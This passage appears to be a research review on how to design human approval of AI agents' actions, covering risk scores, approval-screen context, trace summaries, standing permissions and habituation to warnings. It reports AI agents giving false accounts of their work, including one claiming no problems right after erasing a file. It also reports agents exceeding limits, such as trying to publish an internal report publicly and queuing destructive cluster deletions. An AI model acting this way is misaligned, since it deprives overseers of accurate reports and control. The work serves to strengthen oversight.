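No published experiment in content moderation or agent approval seems to vary the confidence score or risk label people see. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) comes closest for moderation. It found that one model's confidence could often help decide which posts need human review, although it was not consistently calibrated. A second model's confidence was less useful. The study did not test how moderators respond to such scores.

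Studies of other AI systems suggest that wording changes people's impressions more reliably than their decisions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely an AI's messages were to be correct. Hedged messages averaged 56, compared with 67 and 78 for two more confident styles. Hedging is useful only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong, because otherwise people doubt correct and incorrect messages alike.

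General warnings have had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Banners explicitly describing this tendency made the chatbot seem less objective but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples, and warnings reduced how much they adopted an AI's bias. A permanent "AI can make mistakes" banner is therefore a poor substitute for information about the particular action.

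### Choosing what to display

The simplest option is to show no score. This adds no review time and keeps the reviewer's mistakes more independent of the software's, which is valuable when a second person audits actions that the checker allowed. But the reviewer may miss a danger the software has already found.

Showing the score after reviewers make their own decision preserves both judgments. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, many of the radiologists interviewed also wanted to form their own impression first. However, people may then stick with their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. Seeing it raised their accuracy substantially,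 but only to 50%, even though they knew the AI was usually right about 76% of the time. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

To save time, the software can show the score only when it conflicts with the reviewer's decision, and hold the action until the reviewer confirms. If a reviewer then reopened 20 of the 109 flagged actions for a minute each, the extra checks would take 20 minutes a day. Stopping one more harmful action every 30 days would save as much time as those checks take, before counting any extra false alarms.

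Coarse labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" are quick to read and avoid false precision, but they can group actions with very different risks. If "low risk" covered the first two rows of the calibration table, it would apply to 960 of the 1,000 actions and 16 of the 24 harmful ones. Such a label may speed up review mainly because reviewers read less, which is acceptable only for actions that could safely run without review.

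Showing evidence without a verdict has the best experimental support, though mostly from fact-checking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval screens. People stopped 76% of the bad requests with the best one, which stated the combined effect of an agent's steps without calling it a violation. They stopped 68% with a chronological log of the same facts, a difference that could be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best screen, 39 with the log and 16 with a conventional prompt. At 109 actions a day, the extra 17 seconds over the conventional prompt would add about half an hour, so the screen would have to stop one more harmful action roughly every 20 days to justify the extra time.

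The software can also keep the score hidden and use it only to decide who handles each item, which adds no reading time. When Jain and colleagues sent only the low-confidence sentences to people, accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people also had search results and evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a case is usually best left to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. But Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points from routing, partly because the AI's confidence did not identify the questions on which people would do better.

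For a dedicated reviewer of flagged actions, the most defensible starting point is to use the checker's score to route actions, show the evidence behind each flag, and hide the score until the reviewer has decided. If the checker is nearly certain that an action would cause severe harm, the software should block it, because a reviewer who can't see the score might miss the danger and approve the action.

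## Supplying the context a reviewer needs

Evidence shown beside an action helps a reviewer only if it bears on the decision. The reviewer needs to know what the user asked for, what exactly will change, what the agent assumed, whether anyone can undo the change, and where data will go. A prompt that shows only a command reveals part of what will change and often nothing about the other four points.

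### Where each answer comes from

| Question | What to show | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The request and its limits, word for word | The stored conversation |
| What exactly will change? | Files, records or settings, before and after | A trial run or a staged copy |
| What did the agent assume? | Choices that the request left open | The agent, or a second model that reads the trace |
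| Can anyone undo it? | The latest backup or saved version, and what is newer | The backup system or project history |
| Where will data go? | The recipient, and the files the data came from | A record of file reads and connections |

An agent can answer all five questions itself, but its account may contain the same mistake as its action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* sorted reports of damage by how the agent reacted. Where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports and gave a false account of events in 11%. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. These figures cover only published reports of damage, but they are a reason to distrust an agent's account when something may have gone wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of practitioners doubted what agents claimed to be doing.

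Software can establish most of the other facts without relying on the agent. The command `make clean && make` normally rebuilds a program from scratch. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes this command. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will replace, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen, because `make` takes its instructions from a file in the project folder.

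The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there with the network switched off. It records changes to files, attempted connections and reads of password files, and gives the approver a short report. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The approver in this study was a language model, not a person. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and on 102 matching harmless tasks with the same request and command.

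| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing more of the conversation reduced harm but did not help the approver recognise the harmless twins. Predicted effects had the same weakness, probably because a prediction left the approver unsure. Only observed effects reduced both kinds of mistake. Once the model had these, it did slightly better without the conversation, but the damage in these tasks was obvious from the files alone. When a user might have wanted the files deleted, the approver also needs to see the request.

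People may use such a report less well than a model does. A trial run can also be unreliable, because a program can behave differently the second time or detect that it is being tested. Sending an email or making a payment can't be tried out harmlessly, so the software can only show the exact recipient and content.

Finding out where data came from requires a record of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine, but it built that file from raw invoice rows. The paper's monitor records every file's sources and checks them against the user's restrictions. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. The rate fell to 60% without the links between files, 38% without the user's restrictions, and 20% without any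 memory of earlier steps.

Assumptions are the exception, because they are choices the agent made and might not be recorded in any file or log. The screen should label them as the agent's account and separate them from facts the software has checked.

### Three studies of traces and summaries

Many products give the reviewer a trace and leave them to find the answers in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well this works. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew about AI agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

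In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. A trace described each step and showed screenshots, and participants could correct the agent at any point. The final result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium.

The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were two.

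Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of it. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the last page, and a summary of the plan won't show that mistake. But the checklist took longest to use, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. The comparison is weak because each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers.

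The third study therefore linked the checklist to the trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Symbols marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

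| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a catch rate of 54%. They rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the linked checklist, which accounts for the checklist's two additional correct judgements.

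Some of the misplaced confidence may come from the checklists' prominent green ticks, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect made people more confident. They prepared the checklists by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as met got a tick. A real product that relied on the agent's account would make the same mistake.

### What 12 participants can show

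A study with 12 people is good for showing that a problem exists. If a problem affects a quarter of users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 will run into it. The accounts of reasonable-looking processes and unnoticed assumptions are therefore useful to designers, even though all the participants came from one kind of workplace.

Measuring the size of an effect is much harder with so few people. Recognising 13 of 24 wrong answers is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The study would have needed about 160 wrong answers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69%. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study does not show that the linked checklist leaves accuracy unchanged.

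The faster error-finding could also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because several judgements came from the same person. It is plausible, but not established, that checklists raise reviewers' confidence without raising their catch rate, so designers should test for this danger.

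### Adding context to an approval prompt

The four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gave progressively more context. The first was the conventional prompt, with a short description of the action. The second gave the exact details, such as the file and recipient, and the third added the user's instructions and the log. The fourth linked the earlier steps in the log to the pending action and stated their combined effect in a sentence.

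| Screen | Bad requests stopped | Acceptable requests stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Instructions and log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |

People with more context were more willing to object, and they also seem to have been better at telling bad requests from acceptable ones. If the screen with the most context had only made people more willing to object, those who stopped 76% of bad requests would also have stopped about 29% of acceptable ones, twice the actual share. With 20 people in each group, any single step in the table could be due to chance.

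The extra context increased participants' workload ratings from 27 on the first screen to 43 on the last, on a 100-point scale. The summary sentence did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the summary sentence and the same number with the log. For these cases, the researchers suggest showing the chain itself, for instance "invoice rows → `report.csv` → auditor".

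Nobody in this experiment saw a false summary. A confident but wrong sentence about the combined effect might mislead people, as the green ticks may have done.

### Patient histories and earlier images

Radiologists have worked with supporting information for decades, so its benefits and dangers are better documented in radiology. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of what happens when a radiologist knows the patient's symptoms or history. Most found that reports became more accurate, and reading times hardly changed. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9.

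Specific information helped more reliably than general background. Seven readers' accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when they learned exactly where an injured limb hurt, instead of only which part was injured, such as a hand. General histories made no detectable difference in a study of 247 chest X-rays. When a doctor asked whether a feeding tube was in the right place, 95% of radiologists' reports gave its position, compared with 31% when the doctor did not ask. An approval screen could likewise ask a direct question, such as "Should these 40 customers receive this email?" instead of "Allow this action?"

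Timing also mattered in a 1994 experiment with children's X-rays. Readers' accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.75 when they received the patient's history first, 0.69 when they received it after looking, and 0.68 without it. This is consistent with hiding a risk score until the reviewer has decided, because the history helps readers see where to look, while a score suggests a conclusion.

The same information can mislead. In a 1981 study, readers noticed 84% of subtle abnormalities on chest X-rays when the history hinted at them and 38% when it was unrelated. But all nine false alarms were for conditions that the history had suggested. In another study, the doctor's request contained incorrect information in five cases, and in three of them the report became less accurate after the radiologist read the request. A task description could mislead someone reviewing an agent's actions in a similar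 way, for example if it called a folder "temporary" when the folder held the only copy of a report.

Earlier images of the same patient have a different effect. In *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023) reviewed 15 studies. Average specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, was 87.5% with earlier mammograms and 80.5% without. Average sensitivity was no better, at 73.3% with them and 75.8% without.

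The largest study, of about 1.16 million mammograms, suggests why. Readers with earlier images had a sensitivity of 78.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, compared with 87.4% and 14.3% for readers without them. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancer from non-cancer, of about 2.3 with earlier images and 2.2 without. Most of the difference was therefore in the threshold, with readers much less willing to call a woman back when they had earlier images. But doctors found cancer almost twice as often in the women without earlier images, so having the images may not have caused the whole gap.

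An earlier mammogram lets a radiologist dismiss an odd-looking area that has not changed for years, but a slowly growing cancer may also seem unchanged. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* found that radiologists detected more cancers without earlier images than with earlier images from the same manufacturer's equipment. The benefit may depend on the type of lesion. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, earlier images improved overall accuracy for areas of distorted breast tissue, but not for the other kinds of lesion.

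For agents, the closest equivalent is a note such as "You approved this command 12 times last week". It would probably prevent some needless refusals, but it could also hide a change in what the command does. For example, `make clean && make` can do something different if the Makefile has been edited. A screen that shows past approvals should also show what has changed since the last one.

### Conversations and code changes

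Content moderators need context because a post's meaning can depend on the posts before it. "Do it tonight" might encourage a nervous job applicant or incite an attack. Context could also mislead moderators if a hostile argument makes a harmless joke look like a threat. This reasoning is based on how people use language and doesn't show how many more harmful posts moderators would catch with context.

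The same problem arises when an agent acts on a short reply. Suppose the agent lists some test files, the user answers "yes, delete them all", and the agent then asks to delete a folder of customer records. An approval prompt that quotes only the user's last message would make the request look authorised. The prompt also has to include the list that "them" referred to.

In code review, the missing context is often the reason for a change. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes (cited in Wu and colleagues' survey of coding agent users). *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers used comments to clarify a developer's intent more often than AI reviewers did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written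 code than for human-written code.

These studies show that reviewers want explanations, but they don't measure whether a description or a link to related code helps people catch more defects. Fregnan's experiment gives one reason to expect that it would, since reviewers could recognise the faulty discount rule only by comparing the code with its documentation. But if an agent misreads the request and then writes both the code and its description, the description will match the code even though both are wrong, so the reviewer also needs to see the request in the user's own words.

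### The same command shown in two ways

Suppose an agent is updating an online shop. The first version of the prompt reads:

> Allow this shell command?
>
> `rsync -a --delete build/ web01:/srv/shop/`

A reviewer who knows the tool can tell that the command copies the folder `build` to a server called web01 and deletes anything there that `build` does not contain. They cannot tell whether it will delete no files or thousands. A reviewer who does not know the tool sees a routine-looking line containing the word "delete".

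The second version uses the same invented command. Its heading is "Delete 2,318 files from the live shop and update 4?", and it shows these details:

| On the screen | Source |
|---|---|
| **You asked:** "Put the new price list on the shop site. Leave customer uploads alone." | Stored conversation |
| **Files affected:** 1 added, 3 replaced, 2,318 deleted, all of the deletions in `uploads/` | The tool's own preview mode |
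| **Destination:** web01, the live shop server | List of company servers |
| **Current state:** last backup 26 hours ago; 41 of the files to be deleted are newer | Backup log and server |
| **The agent's assumption, not checked:** `build/` contains everything the site needs | Agent |

The reviewer can now refuse within seconds, explain why, and tell the agent to copy the price list without deleting anything. They need no special knowledge of `rsync` to do this. They also know that a mistaken approval would permanently destroy 41 customers' files, if each had uploaded one, and that the company could restore the rest.

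The reviewer has to compare the user's request with the command's effect, because no single line is enough to decide. If the user had written "remove all the old uploads", the same deletions might have been correct. If `build` had contained a current copy of the uploads, the preview would have listed no deletions and the command would have been safe. The approval screen should therefore show the request and the effect next to each other.

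The screen shows the command's effect without labeling the command a violation, and leaves the comparison to the reviewer, as the best screen in the approval experiment did. The software should repeat the preview just before the command runs, in case the result has changed.

### Layering the detail

The approval screen should first show every fact that could change the decision. In the shop example, these are the request, the deletions, the destination, the state of the backup and the unchecked assumption. The 2,318 file names would fill dozens of pages, so the list can open when the reviewer clicks "2,318 deleted". Another click can open a file or the step in the trace where the agent chose the command.

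The heading should state the action's most important effect, because many people read little else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 25% focus on the command or title. A heading such as "Allow this shell command?" doesn't tell skimmers what the command would do.

Designers can't rely on reviewers to open the second layer. Some participants in the Microsoft studies did not look at every screenshot that supported a claim, and others believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. Good links may help a little. In the third study, where the checklist led straight to the relevant step, everyone used the trace at some point, compared with only half in the second study.

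Grouping effects by consequence keeps the first layer short. An accurate total such as "2,322 files affected" would hide the deletions among the updates, and an alphabetical list would put the uploads near the end. Caper's reports show that a designer can leave out most of the raw record of a command's activity. The typical record was 62.5 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 words, and the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, or about 150 words. When a report grows too long, Caper groups files by folder and then replaces them with counts, but it always states how much it has omitted.

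Short reports can omit details a reviewer needs. In one of Caper's test cases, a deployment tool replaced a program's code with the comment "removed". A list of changed files would have shown the program's name and looked normal. When the researchers left out the before-and-after text, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, although a difference of six tasks could be chance. For a small change to an important file, the changed lines belong in the first layer.

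The screen also has to show what the software could not find out. If the backup server does not answer, the line should read "Backup: unknown", because reviewers may take a missing line to mean there is no problem. Information is missing more often in practice than in a laboratory, since few companies record everything their agents do. With incomplete records, the monitor in the approval paper detected only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps. When it blocked every action it was unsure about, agents could finish 77% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain actions to a person instead and naming the missing evidence on the screen.

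## What one approval covers and how it is given

A person can approve a single command, a plan with many steps, every future command of a certain kind, or work that the agent has already finished. Larger approvals mean fewer interruptions, but the person accepts more without seeing it.

| What the person approves | What they can know at that moment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The exact command and, after a trial run, its effects | It completes a harmful sequence, or the agent has left out a necessary step |
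| A plan | The goal, the order of the steps and the main choices | The agent carries out a step badly or departs from the plan |
| A standing permission | The kind of action, and how it has gone so far | A later action fits the rule but does something the person never pictured |
| A finished result | The actual files, messages and records | The harm is already done, or the person checks the wrong thing |

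These forms work best together. Someone who approves a plan to "clean up old customer records" has accepted the goal but can't know which records the agent will choose. The software should treat that approval as covering the reversible steps, then ask for approval again, showing the list of records, before the agent permanently deletes anything.

### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. But plans also contain more to object to, so the gap could arise even if people read them no more carefully than single actions.

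If a user would refuse 3% of steps, and each refusal were independent of the others, 39% of 16-step plans would contain at least one step they would refuse.

A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design or have just thought of a new requirement. This causes little disruption because the agent has not started, whereas refusing an action interrupts work in progress. Users also tend to ask for plans when a task is difficult, so the first proposal is more likely to need changes. To compare the quality of review, researchers would have to put the same known faults into plans and action prompts.

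### Faulty plans that looked plausible

One experiment gives reason to doubt that people review plans well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

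The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often, about 87% of the time when the published rates for each task are averaged. That would mean a d′ of zero, which slightly exaggerates their failure because a flawed plan did not always lead to a wrong result. For example, the agent still repaid a credit card correctly 78% of the time when no one intervened.

The currency task was a clearer failure. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time. Even so, at least 80% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. None of them got the right result by approving each action, because the agent never proposed the missing transaction. Of the people who could edit the plan, 10–13% got the right result.

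But editing also damaged good plans. The three sound plans started with the top score of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. In an alarm-setting task, success fell from 89–95% without plan editing to 75–82% with it. So a high rate of edits or rejections doesn't prove that people are improving the plans.

Checking individual actions helped most in a task to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate was 22–23% when people checked each action and 3–6% when they did not. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding.

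Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would avoid many of these errors, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Participants also had only a small bonus at stake. The experiment supports using plan review to look for missing steps and action review to look for wrong choices, rather than relying on either one for both.

### Choosing among the possible responses

A reviewer who can only allow or refuse an action has no good way to handle one that is nearly right. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has offered developers two kinds of confirmation. With user confirmation, the person accepts or declines the proposed action, which suits a yes-or-no question such as whether to cancel a booking. With return of control, the agent passes the action and its details to the developer's application, which can let a person change them before it carries out the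 action and reports the result to the agent. This is better when a detail such as the booking date might need correcting.

Seven responses cover most situations:

- **Allow once** is the safest form of approval, because it applies only to the action on the screen.
- **Allow always** saves time on routine actions but creates a standing permission. It should not be the default button.
- **Edit** corrects a small mistake quickly. The software has to check the edited action against its rules again, because the person may have introduced a new error.
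- **Refuse with a reason** tells the agent what to avoid as well as which command to drop.
- **Ask** lets the reviewer get a missing fact before deciding. The software should answer from its own records where it can, since the agent may repeat its mistake.
- **Defer** leaves the action waiting for a better-informed colleague. If nobody answers by the deadline, the request should expire as a refusal.
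- **Hand over control** lets the person do a step personally, such as entering a password. The agent must then look at the new state of the system before it continues.

An incident at Anthropic shows why the reason for a refusal matters. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. If the user had answered only "no", the agent might have looked for another public site, whereas "Keep this report inside the company" would have ruled out all public sites.

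People use the more detailed responses when they have them. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants could let an action proceed, give written feedback or specify a different action. They specified an action 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. Specifying an action gives the person more control but requires them to know which action is right.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets the user edit the plan before work starts, interrupt the agent, and take over the browser and hand it back. It also asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse. These controls let users fix the errors they notice, but Microsoft's own studies of the system found that users overlooked many.

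### Permissions that outlast the decision

Granting a standing permission assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. In the earlier cost example, an action was worth reviewing only if its chance of harm was above about 0.7%. When a rule first lets an agent install software packages without review, the risk of each install might be well below that limit. If the agent later moves to a project that uses packages from unknown publishers, the risk could rise above the limit, but no approval prompt would appear because the rule would still apply.

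The breadth of the rule also matters, since a rule for one named test script allows much less than a rule for all Python commands. When a user switches to auto mode, Anthropic's software suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code until the user leaves that mode. In the meantime, the commands those rules covered go through the automated check.

Software could also infer a permission from a person's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided whether it could share data such as a passport number or a list of favourite films to complete a request. They could say yes or no, either for that request or permanently. The researchers then trained a system to predict the permanent decisions from each person's other answers and from the answers of similar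 people.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. In the terms used for reviewers, it stopped about 85% of the sharing that people would have refused and 15% of the sharing they would have allowed, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the 26% of requests it was most confident about. A user would still have to decide 74 of every 100 requests, and the system would get one or two of the other 26 wrong.

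The system's accuracy depended heavily on having the person's earlier decisions. With none, it was 66.9%, slightly worse than the 69% it would have achieved by allowing every request. With one to four, it rose to 77.7%.

Past decisions predicted new ones poorly when a person's preferences changed with the subject. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied decisions from one group of subjects to the other. Preferences also varied by tool within a subject. For travel requests, people gave permanent permission 51% of the time for a weather tool but only 18% for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.

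An accurate prediction can also repeat a person's mistake. When participants wrongly believed a request needed a piece of data, they gave permanent permission to share it 30% of the time. A system that learns from those answers will keep sharing the data. The 85.1% figure also excludes all cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may have been the hardest to predict. Wu and colleagues present the system as a first exploration and say that people would still need ways to make decisions themselves, revoke permissions and give feedback.

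Predicted permissions are therefore easiest to justify for low-risk data and for situations close to those the person has already judged. A rule should name the data, the recipient and the purpose, and the software should ask again if any of these change. The rule should expire at the end of the project. Users also need a list of their active permissions so that they can find and revoke rules they have forgotten.

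### What browser warnings show about repeated prompts

Web browsers have shown security warnings for decades, and researchers have measured how people respond to them. An SSL warning appears when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people bypass to reach the site. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox.

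People heed some warnings. In 2013, Firefox users clicked through only about 7% of the browser's malware warnings. Clicking through an SSL warning can also be the right decision, because many of them come from harmless mistakes in a website's settings.

At the time, Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site and Chrome could not, which may explain some of the gap between them. Remembered decisions also make approval rates for agents harder to interpret. A developer who refuses one command once and allows a different command 19 times approves 95% of prompts if the software asks every time, but 50% if they choose "allow always" at the first opportunity, even though their judgement is the same.

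To find out how much the design mattered, Felt and colleagues showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. The experiment covered seven designs and about 131,000 warnings in total. The copy lowered the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%, and the rate stayed steady for the ten days of the study. Pictures of a policeman or a traffic light did not lower it, and Google's house style made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the copy's wording, layout or default button caused the drop.

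The design discouraged people from proceeding, but the study did not measure whether they became better at telling a dangerous site from a badly configured one. Malkin and Egelman (2018) later surveyed more than 6,000 browser users for *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*. They noted that better designs had made people more likely to obey warnings, although earlier research suggested that many still did not understand them.

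### How attention fades, and what changing the appearance achieves

Habituation begins before people consciously decide to ignore a prompt. The brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and responds less if they match. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues observed this over a five-day working week using brain scans and eye tracking. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. It fell less when the warnings changed in appearance, for example with a red background, a symbol or a short animation.

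The researchers then tested whether this affected behaviour. In a three-week field experiment, students installed and ranked phone apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

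At the start, people rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, they rejected 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. The changing design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline, but people who saw it still accepted almost a quarter of the risky apps at the end.

A break also helped in the field. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when people saw the warning after at least a day's break. That gain was about as large as the decline over 29 warnings, so someone who answers dozens of prompts in a session might lose it before the session ends.

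These results probably overstate how long a changing design would work for coding agents. The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day, or 71 in three weeks, and over a third were for risky apps. A developer may see 71 prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless actions, and could get used to all 16 of the study's designs within a week. The analysis also covered only the risky apps, so it can't show whether people recognised danger better or had become more reluctant to install anything.

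Habituation can also spread from harmless notifications to serious warnings that look like them. It may therefore help to reserve a distinct layout for irreversible actions instead of changing the look of every prompt. Buttons for routine actions should stay in familiar places, because constant changes slow people down and cause slips.

### Delays, typed confirmation and required reasons

Designers can also make approval take more effort, but a second "Are you sure?" click does little unless it adds something new to consider. In the Chrome experiment, 98% of people who took the first step past the copied Firefox warning also took the second. Firefox's real warning had a further step, a window with technical information, and 15% of the people who reached it turned back.

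Requiring effort works better when it directs people to the detail that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested warnings in which people had to wait for the important text to appear, move the mouse across it or retype it before they could choose the risky option. They could choose the safe option immediately. In one experiment, the warning named the software's publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". The best designs cut the share of people who chose the risky option by up to half.

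Another experiment habituated people by showing them the same message many times, then changed the text to an important instruction. People with the more demanding designs were two to three times as likely to act on the instruction the first time it appeared. This is consistent with the finding that delays fail to cure the low-prevalence effect, because a delay before answering a visual search doesn't show people where to look the way a delay that reveals one crucial line does.

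A follow-up experiment in 2014 varied how often people saw the message beforehand. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) report in *Replication* that people habituated less to the designs that required more interaction. With practice, people moved the mouse across the text faster, but retyping stayed slow, so the experimenters recommended the mouse movement for general use.

Reviewers should have to retype something only for rare and severe actions, and what they type should be a fact about the action. Before an agent deletes 2,318 files from a live shop, the reviewer could type "2,318" or the name of the server. Typing "yes" would soon become as automatic as clicking. Even typing a fact may lose its effect if reviewers have to do it fifty times a day.

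People are also more careful when a mistake costs them money. Busse and colleagues repeated the habituation experiment with and without money at stake, with 1,236 participants. Those with money at stake earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost all their accumulated bonuses if they ignored an important instruction. They ignored fewer instructions than the other participants, and larger bonuses had a stronger effect. A first loss made people slightly more careful, at least briefly. This supports the objection that Anthropic's testers were less careful because the code was not theirs. However, the participants' main task was to read the messages, while a developer's main task is to finish a program.

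There is less evidence for requiring people to give reasons. The closest comparison is a laboratory study of email warnings by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, described by Busse and colleagues. People were less prone to habituation when the warnings suited the situation and they were told that others could read their answers. But Busse and colleagues consider the auditing too much work to be realistic in many settings. Without an audit, people would probably fill a compulsory text box with "ok" and "needed for task". It is better to require written reasons only when someone overrides a block on a severe action, and to have a colleague read them.

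### When another safeguard does more than a prompt

An undo function doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger in advance. It prevents more lasting harm than an approval prompt if people notice and fully reverse a larger share of mistakes than they would have stopped at the prompt. That is easy if they would have stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. If they would have stopped 60%, undo has to work well, because people who notice 70% of mistakes in time and can completely repair 80% of those will correct only 56%. Undo also saves the time it takes to approve harmless actions, so it may still be the better choice when the remaining mistakes are minor.

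Undo works well for edits to files and records that keep old versions, but much less well for actions with side effects. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Restarting those jobs would not have recovered the work done since their last save. Backups must also be beyond the agent's reach, or the same mistake could destroy them.

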